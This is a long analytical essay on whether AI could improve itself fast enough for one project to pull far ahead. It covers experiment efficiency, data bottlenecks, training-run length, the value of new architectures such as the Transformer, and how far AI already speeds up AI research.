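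AI researchers could **design better experiments**, stop hopeless ones early and skip those whose results they can predict. This reply assumes that people now waste much of their computing power and that good judgement can replace a large part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a similar idea in *TasteVal*. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time each model or expert needed to reach the same score.

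Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a range of 1.15 to 4.4. On these tasks, switching from the expert to the model saved as much time as using a chip 2.3 times as fast would. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

But the tasks were small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months, a much slower improvement than in their efficiency. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, though none of the human experts' did either. The models may therefore be getting better at finding good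 combinations of known methods, which could run out.

To test more directly whether thinking can replace experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments. This raised the total cost by 53 percent and its efficiency by 38 percent, though the gain was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The accuracy of the best predictions was about halfway between that of simply guessing that the last score would repeat and the limit set by random variation between runs. This means some experiments can already be skipped, but many still have to be run.

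Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than on computing power itself. Eth and Davidson noted for Forethought that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments as well as training runs. If software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow, which raises the limit on progress.

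This works only if small or cheap experiments show what will happen in the largest models. Often they don't, and some architectures work well only at large scale. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. The reverse also happens. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but this became one of the most valuable methods for later models.

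Davidson answers that the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen over the past ten years, because those runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. But the number of researchers rose steeply over the same period, so a lack of large experiments may have made each researcher less productive while their total output kept growing.

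The formula treats its two inputs alike, so it also sets a ceiling on what more chips can do for a fixed number of researchers. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, far faster than AI companies' staff. With a ρ of −0.4, the extra chips should have become almost worthless long ago, yet companies still pay enormous sums for them and keep hiring. Neither input seems close to a ceiling, which is good evidence against a strongly negative ρ in the simple formula. This reply holds only if raw computing power is the relevant input. If researchers need experiments close to the largest size, the number they can run hasn't grown a thousandfold, and past growth is much weaker evidence about where the ceiling lies.

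Davidson adds that a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold seems implausible to him, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. This is an informed guess, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree. He also notes that industries find substitutes more easily over decades than within a year, because they invent new ways of working. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within weeks, but only if they could find better methods without running many experiments. Finally, he points to several routes to better AI, such as improving the programs around a model. A company needs only one route that takes little computing power, provided that route improves AI enough.

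Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says the difference matters little in the early stages, but with 1,000 times the labour, the speed-up is tenfold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if it is 0. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, within a year and without new chips, better software will improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would. Ho is more sceptical and expects strong bottlenecks, yet in February 2026 he put the chance of about the same event at 15 percent, which is within Davidson's range.

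### Whether progress depends on data

More efficient algorithms and more AI researchers may also not be enough if models lack good training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters label all progress not explained by computing power "algorithmic progress", though much of it comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference almost entirely to training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of computer-generated maths, code and test-like questions.

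Millidge also points to the money AI companies spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training material, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year. He admits he has no detailed measurements. As a simple test, he proposes training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same computing power each time.

In September 2026, Patel and Han ran a test of this kind for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, training small models with publicly available designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with only 3.7 times for better designs and training methods. The two gains were largely independent, so a project with an excellent design and old data would have missed the larger one.

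The experiment probably understates the value of design. Much research on models has gone into making large training runs possible, a benefit that small runs don't show. Small models also benefit more from careful data selection because they can absorb less. The tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and the data that improves scores on them may differ from the data that improves programming or research.

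If data matters this much, it could become a limit. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and repeatedly filtering a fixed archive eventually yields little more improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) among those who see a shortage of good data as a possible bottleneck. They cite the same paper for a way out, in which economic growth from AI produces more data. A project that withholds its AI from customers would have less of that data to learn from.

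AI systems may also be able to make the data they need. Companies increasingly train models in artificial environments, such as a copy of a shopping website or a programming task with automatic tests, where a program scores the model's attempts. Cunningham and colleagues regard better filtering of web pages as a one-time gain, but think that companies can expand the supply of such environments and that AI could help design them. Ho considers it possible that better environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion. Patel and Han relay a similar point from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that much past progress in data came from trying different selections and keeping the one that worked best, which automated researchers could also do.

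However, each trial of a dataset means training another model, so getting around a data shortage this way uses computing power. Automatic scoring also works best where a program can recognise a right answer. It is much harder to build an environment that teaches a model which research questions are worth years of work. Millidge sees the need for so much specially made data as a sign that current systems still lack an essential ability to learn, and says it has made him expect advanced AI somewhat later.

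### Why a burst of progress may stall

AI may speed up some parts of research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce what they call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. In their example, training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. The costs of the two add up, so overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the parts in this way:

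1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so that A is 1 and each process takes half of the computing power. AI then makes the second process ten times as efficient. A₂ rises to 20, but A rises only to 1.82. Another tenfold gain raises A₂ to 200 but A only to 1.98. A can never exceed 2, because the first process still uses as much computing power as before.

The feedback weakens as AI improves the second process. At the start, a 1 percent gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5 percent. After the two tenfold gains, the same 1 percent gain raises A by only 0.01 percent, so further improvements to the second process hardly make the next AI any better. Someone who measured the feedback early could find it strong enough to sustain itself and wrongly conclude that it would stay that way.

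The size of the spurt depends on how much of the work AI can improve. If the second process had used 90 percent of the computing power at the start, the limit would have been tenfold instead of twofold. The stall would end if AI learned to improve the first process, or if people improved it. Some parts have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50 percent of their capacity can at most double its efficiency.

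Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new architecture takes far more, because it means training new models, perhaps very large ones. AI may therefore speed up routine optimisation before it speeds up the search for better architectures. A project that got ahead through quick gains in the easier work would then slow down at a bottleneck its rivals had not yet reached, giving them time to catch up.

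## How long each round of self-improvement takes

The length of a round depends on how much of the system a project has to rebuild each time, and so partly on the system's design. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could improve itself within hours. Davidson, Eth and Houlden's equations leave out the months that a company may need to train a new model before a better training method helps its AI researchers.

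### Growth with and without a vertical asymptote

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) works out how this delay affects the mathematics. In the usual models, capability A grows at a rate proportional to some power of A, and any power above 1 produces a vertical asymptote, a date before which A passes every finite level. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows at the rate A², it reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time, 100 after another 0.09, and 1,000 after another 0.009, and the asymptote is at 1 unit.

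In these models, all growth that is faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shows that this is a peculiarity of powers. Between the two kinds of growth lies the equation

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, but slowly. It doubles when A goes from 1,000 to a million, while under A² it would rise a thousandfold. The number of zeros in A therefore doubles at regular intervals, so A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

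Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this case is narrow, since growth would slow down again if ideas became even slightly harder to find, but the case is no longer narrow once each round takes time.

### Why rounds of fixed length rule out an asymptote

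If each round of improvement takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each raises capability from one finite level to another, so the project's capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are.

In the example with A², suppose one unit of time is three months. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after three months. If A instead rises by A² once per three-month round, it has no asymptote but still grows extremely fast. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of the year, and the fifth round takes it past three million.

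For capability to approach a vertical asymptote, infinitely many rounds must fit before some date, so their lengths have to shrink towards zero. If the first round takes 6 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...). Capability then passes every finite level within that year, even if each round adds the same amount.

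The rounds must also shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. If they last 6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 months and so on (6 divided by the number of the round), 30 of them fit into two years, but no finite period can hold infinitely many. Ord proves that an asymptote appears exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity, so larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

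The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. If AI did the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the researchers' speed. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord finds the model instructive but impractical, partly because factories need time to produce a new generation of chips.

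The halving example also soon becomes absurd, since its tenth round lasts about nine hours and its twentieth 30 seconds. Ord therefore expects the generation time to reach a floor. If each round improves capability by 20 percent and rounds shorten from six months to two weeks, growth speeds up from 44 percent to about 115-fold a year. A rival three months behind goes from half a round behind to about six. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential at the new rate until the system approaches some limit on its capability. Ord considers this sequence quite plausible.

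If Ord is right, measurements of returns also can't establish by themselves that growth is heading for an asymptote. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, the economic models would predict an asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, there would never be one. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would help show how much further progress could speed up. The absence of an asymptote would be little comfort because, as he points out, a steady tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

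### What a project has to redo

A developer who wants a substantially new architecture usually has to train a new model from random weights. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of the largest language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020.

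Epoch AI expected training runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, around 2027. A developer that starts a long run commits to today's methods and chips, and one that waits can start with better ones and overtake it. In a simple model, the best run length is the time efficiency takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.35, which gives a best length of 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same calculation would give about one month. An intelligence explosion would therefore give developers a strong reason to shorten their runs.

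Training a small model is already quick. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a model with 3.8 billion weights in 43 hours on eight chips. The model scored well above GPT-2 on a set of language tests, but a model of that size is far too weak to do the research that recursive self-improvement requires.

More efficient training could let developers train larger models in short runs. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one fiftieth of the computing power. A gain of that size could cut a 100-day run to two days. Magic instead used it to train a better model, with ten times as much computing power. Other developers seem to have made the same choice, since their runs got longer while their algorithms became more efficient.

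Large pretraining runs still improve models. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reports that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, its largest run up to then, and that earlier models were closely involved in overseeing the training. OpenAI has also measured how well its models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict code they did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes those measurements as evidence that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, still brings gains. A project that skipped pretraining to keep its rounds short would lose those gains.

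A company can release models often even if each round of self-improvement is long. If it starts a three-month training run every month, it can release a model every month, but each new training method still takes three months to start helping with research.

**Further training** adjusts an existing model's weights with new data or reinforcement learning. This avoids repeating the most expensive work and is usually faster than starting again, but the model keeps most of its architecture.

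The quickest changes are to the software around a model, often called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and instructions and lets it check its work. Ord estimates that designing a better scaffold takes seconds, compared with months for better pretraining and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. An agent can rewrite its scaffold and use the new version immediately. Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

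Scaffold changes can take effect without a new training run, much as fission in Fermi's reactor released prompt neutrons almost instantly. If scaffold changes alone kept leading to further improvements, AI progress could speed up enormously. Otherwise, the feedback has to wait for the next training run.

A system could also **learn during use**. Today's models can take notes and look things up while they work, but their weights usually stay fixed until the developer trains them again. A design that updated the weights during work would shorten each round by removing the wait between learning something and using it. But the updates could erase older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A company running thousands of copies would also need a way to combine what they learned, and its safety test results would go out of date as the system changed.

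### Whether retraining blocks a software intelligence explosion

If every new generation needs a long training run, faster research may shorten each round by less than the research speedup suggests. Suppose a company does 12 months of research and then trains for 3 months. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the round shrinks from 15 months to 4.2, less than a fourfold speedup, and even instant research would still leave the 3 months of training.

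Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that training can speed up too. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one. Forethought roughly estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If the company uses a sixth doubling to halve its training time, training keeps up with research. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios by much more. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two.

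This reply works only while training runs can keep getting shorter. If each halving of run length takes six doublings in software, cutting a run from 100 days to one day takes a trillionfold improvement, near the middle of the range where Davidson and Houlden expect software to reach its limits. In the extreme case, a 10,000-fold improvement is enough. A minimum length for training runs would therefore matter most in the fastest takeoffs, where a single project has the best chance of pulling far ahead of its rivals.

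Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which training runs have not become shorter by the time AI takes over the research. Software initially doubles every two to six weeks, depending on the case. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day first run | With retraining, after a 30-day first run |
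|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long in this case, a much larger delay than 20 percent. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take about three months when AI takes over the research. Large gains from changes that need no retraining, such as better tools, could still make it that fast.

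The spreadsheet splits the chips between research and training, and new training adds continuously to what the AI has already learned, so it does not really model training from scratch. Because no round has a minimum length, capability can become infinite despite Ord's theorem. The figures are better read as the time until some limit stops the process. Further training also starts slowly in this model. After 60 days, the AI's effective training has grown by only about 60 percent, because the original 100 days still make up most of the total.

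When Forethought added retraining to its larger simulation, the results hardly changed. Three years of progress fit into one year in 57 percent of simulations with retraining and 56 percent without it. One reason is that the simulation also lets training runs lengthen when progress slows, which makes slowdowns gentler. Another reason is that it begins with a jump in the pace of software research, typically eightfold, and Forethought says its estimate of this jump already allows for training time. But if a round now takes 15 months, an eightfold speed-up would require a new generation in less than two months, which is shorter than a three-month training run. The result therefore assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs or can improve their systems a great deal without retraining.

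### Rewriting code and retraining weights

Forethought quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 report as allowing for an intelligence explosion that lasts "months or years, or days or seconds". The short end of that range followed naturally from the kind of AI he had in mind, whose skills programmers write directly into its code. If such an AI understands its code, it can change a rule, restart and be better immediately.

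A language model's code is short, and most of its skills are in billions of weights that no programmer wrote. An AI can rewrite the training program in minutes, but this doesn't change the model already running. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, but that no AI designs its own successor without people. AI systems rewrite much of the code behind their successors, as Yudkowsky expected, but most of those changes make the AI more capable only after training.

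Yudkowsky's picture would be much more accurate if AIs understood their own weights well enough to edit them directly, or if they learned during use, so that a better learning method could start improving the running system immediately. It would also be more accurate if changes to the scaffold kept making the AI better at finding further changes. A company could test this by letting a model with fixed weights improve its own scaffold for several weeks. Rounds could realistically take hours if the gains kept coming at the same pace or faster, but if the gains faded until a new model arrived, the length of a round would still depend on the training run.

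## How much a new architecture has been worth

A project with slow rounds of improvement could still pull ahead if one round produced a much better design. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single discovery could be worth that much, and they argued over a 2017 program for the board game Go as a test case.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained earlier versions of its Go program, AlphaGo, on records of expert games. Those versions used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Within three days it was better than any human player, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then.

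In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge, and parts made by many specialised companies, to stop any one project from racing ahead. But people had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better after its designers discarded all of it. A single laboratory had done this with a simpler architecture than before. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, without self-improvement. Yudkowsky had lost money betting against such fast progress.

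Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had argued that simple tools would not be enough, because software that does a wide range of jobs usually combines many of them in complicated ways. He had never denied that people would find more such tools.

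Readers of the exchange pointed out that the method depended heavily on features of Go. The program could see the whole board, choose from a limited list of moves and play out millions of games under exact rules, none of which is possible in most business or scientific work. Yudkowsky had accepted that Go was a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. One reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change his mind.

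Large language models have since supplied much of that record, because successive models have become far more capable with broadly the same design. This weakens Hanson's reply. But the models learn from human writing, so they don't support the lesson Yudkowsky drew about human knowledge. Much of their improvement also came from larger training runs. Yudkowsky has said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity they needed and how far they improved without rewriting themselves. He added that this made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

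### How fast training methods have improved

One impressive program is weak evidence of what a better design is usually worth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the improvement in training methods as a whole, using the sizes, amounts of training text and word-prediction scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted an equation in which better methods have the same effect as multiplying model size and training data by a factor that grows steadily each year. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

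That estimate covers only pretraining. In February 2026, Ho gave a best guess for Epoch AI of about tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. The choice of figure matters for forecasts because, over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 243-fold and a tenfold gain to 100,000-fold.

Both figures are uncertain. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Simpler calculations can be very wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a normal month of progress would imply that methods improve about 240-million-fold in a year.

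These estimates also measure much more than architecture. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the second about a million times as efficient. Yet their designs are fairly similar, and Ho doubts that the differences could explain a gain that large. He attributes much of it to better data, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also found that data brought the larger gain. Ho's other explanation is that some designs bring larger gains as training runs grow.

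### One large change and many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular discoveries. They began with ablation experiments on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

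| Newer component | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the signals) before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| The AdamW method of adjusting weights, compared with plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| The SwiGLU activation function, which shapes each layer's output | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05-fold |

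These gains overlap. Four changes since the original Transformer would have made training 3.55 times as efficient if their separate effects multiplied, but together they made it only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and his colleagues compare this to testing modern engines by putting a Model T Ford's engine into a modern car. The car would run terribly, partly because the old engine doesn't fit the new parts, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

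They next compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can draw directly on any earlier word. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured how quickly prediction error fell towards the lowest possible level. With compute C, the error above that level was proportional to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

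Although the exponents look similar, halving the remaining error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

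The other change whose value grew with scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Under OpenAI's Kaplan rule, from 2020, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, from 2022, the developer would increase both about tenfold. Gundlach and his colleagues calculated the difference from published formulas rather than new training runs.

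| Change | Estimated gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer trained by the Kaplan rule | 352-fold |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Together | About 3,360-fold |

Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. The move to the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, and the better scaling rule brings this to 88 percent. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and his colleagues had estimated. Better data could help explain the gap. In small training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. By comparison, chips that double in performance every two years, as in Moore's law, would improve 32-fold in a decade.

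The estimate for 2023 extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the large training runs of 2023 used about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM run. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Few researchers have worked on making LSTMs scale, so better tuning might also have improved the LSTM's scaling. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grew within the tested range is much more secure than the figure of 352.

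The list of changes whose value depends on scale may also be too short. Gundlach and his colleagues assigned a fixed twofold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, in which each word passes through only some parts of the network. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which kept growing with compute.

If these results hold, one discovery improved pretraining more than all the other changes to design and training combined. That is lumpier progress than Hanson expected. But the gain grew gradually as companies bought more chips, and part of what looks like steady invention since 2017 may be the growing benefit of an old idea. For example, if mixture-of-experts Transformers keep getting larger, their measured advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers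 stays fixed at twofold.

Hanson said that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence than one. A candidate for the second is training models to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. It did not change the network's structure, so it counts as architecture only in the debaters' wider sense. It also came seven years after the Transformer and made each use of the model more expensive. Developers have kept making smaller design changes too. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* notes that by 2025 large developers were adopting bolder changes than in 2022 to 2024, such as DeepSeek's new form of attention, the step in which a Transformer relates words to each other.

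### A better design may need more chips

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a scenario that begins with a small team finding a much better architecture. If a design's value depends on scale, such a team may lack the compute to benefit from it. According to the curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a project with 100 times as much compute gets an efficiency gain about six times as large from switching to the Transformer.

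Cunningham and colleagues show the extreme case with a toy model. Economists usually assume that capability C equals the quality of the algorithms A times training compute T. In the toy model, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a small project has algorithms of quality 100 and 100 units of compute, so its capability is 10,000. It then finds a design ten times as good, but its capability stays at 10,000 because it has too little compute to use the improvement. A larger rival has the old algorithms and 1,000 units of compute, so its capability is 100,000. If the rival copies the new design, its capability rises tenfold to a million.

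Real designs are less extreme, since the Transformer helped even in tiny experiments. But a small team may also struggle to recognise a design that only shows its value at large scale. Scale-dependence therefore favours the project that already has the most chips, which can find such designs more easily and gain more from them.

Larger training runs also make a design harder to keep exclusive among the largest projects, because a second project needs less skill to notice what the first has found. Forethought's note describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss a gain that large.

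The same problem affects a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Changes that help equally at every scale produced a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 percent a year, the low rate that ruled out an explosion in Tadepalli's model. According to Ho, estimates of the returns to research should rise severalfold if software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. But they should fall if much of that improvement came from using more training compute, because researchers would then deserve less of the credit. He concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible.

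Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found designs that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. They had little reason to look for designs that make the most of a fixed number of chips, as university laboratories do to some extent. An AI told to improve itself on the chips it had might look for such designs and find ones that developers missed. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, and such designs may not exist. Forethought adds that each increase in compute may reveal designs that were undetectable before, so if an intelligence explosion began with far more chips, there might be more to discover than the past record suggests.

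### What AI systems have found by searching

AI systems have begun to look for improvements to AI training. Their clearest successes are in low-level code, where their improvements let chips do the same calculations faster without changing the model's design. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. It made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened their training by 1 percent. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even eliminating it could have saved no more than that.

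A gain like this may be easy to keep, because code written for Google's own chips is of little use to a company with different ones. But it is far too small to prevent rivals from catching up.

AI systems have also searched for new designs. In July 2025, a team in China reported that its system ASI-Arch had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 new forms of linear attention, a substitute for the Transformer's usual attention that takes less compute. The system tested them in small models, and those tests cannot show whether an advantage will grow or disappear in a large one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, how an advantage changes with model size is the most important thing to know about a new architecture.

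More search has not reliably brought larger discoveries. In July 2026, METR published a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing gains. The data on the agents' progress come from a single run, and a better search method might do more with the same models.

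Jaffe and Sherburn's tests likewise found no newly invented components, and no publicly known discovery by an AI system has come close to the Transformer. But models are improving quickly. An AI that found such a design would still need a project with enough chips to test it.

### How long inventors kept large advances to themselves

A large discovery gives one project a lasting lead only if rivals can't soon use it too. The best-known advances did not stay with their inventors for long.

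| Advance | When it became public | An early rival to use or match it |
|---|---|---|
| The Transformer (Google) | June 2017, as a paper | OpenAI's first GPT model, after about a year |
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind) | October 2017, as a paper | Facebook's ELF OpenGo, after about seven months |
| The Chinchilla rule (DeepMind) | March 2022, as a paper | Meta's first Llama model, after about eleven months |
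| Step-by-step reasoning (OpenAI's o1) | September 2024, as a product | DeepSeek's R1, after about four months |

The first three cases provide little evidence about secrecy, because the inventors published their methods. Google could have kept the Transformer private, but in 2017 it had no way to know how much the design would be worth at the scale of 2023 models. When a design's gains grow with compute, its inventor may give it away before its value is clear.

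OpenAI kept the details of o1's training to itself, but DeepSeek still came close within months while using less training compute, possibly by learning from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Those months are counted from o1's release, though, and OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that. One case can't show how long a company could hide a larger advance, particularly if it used the advance only in its own research and sold nothing that revealed it.

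A developer with a secret advantage should get better performance from the same amount of compute than its rivals do. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for this effect in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of compute, shared methods, the developer and the individual model.

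Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Microsoft ranked highest, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. These figures reflect better data and help from larger models as well as architecture. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained heavily on computer-generated text, and counts of training compute usually leave out the larger models that produce that text.

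Among the best models, the developer's methods mattered much less. Compute explained 77 percent of the top model's performance in the first year of the data and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Over that period, the compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared made training 7.5 times as efficient. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay far ahead without more compute than its rivals.

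The data end before reasoning models had spread widely, and companies rarely publish how much compute their largest models used. The analysis also assumes that each developer's efficiency stayed fixed for the whole period. A secret method that a company used for only a few months would therefore appear mostly as a difference between its own models. Even after allowing for release dates, the more efficient models from the same developer got about 41 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones. Specialised training and ordinary trial and error could account for much of this difference, but a short-lived secret could also have contributed.

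## How strongly AI is speeding up AI research now

AI systems can speed up research by writing code, running experiments and finding many small improvements faster than people do, even if they don't discover another Transformer. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators tried to measure how much this helps. Their figures range from almost nothing to eightfold, mostly because they measured different things.

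### What the companies count

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the 2026 essay in which Favaro and Clark gave their narrow definition of recursive self-improvement. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

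Code is also only one part of research. Eight times as much code may not mean eight times as many projects, because engineers may write more code per project now that it takes them so little time. Kwa (2026), of METR, tried several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

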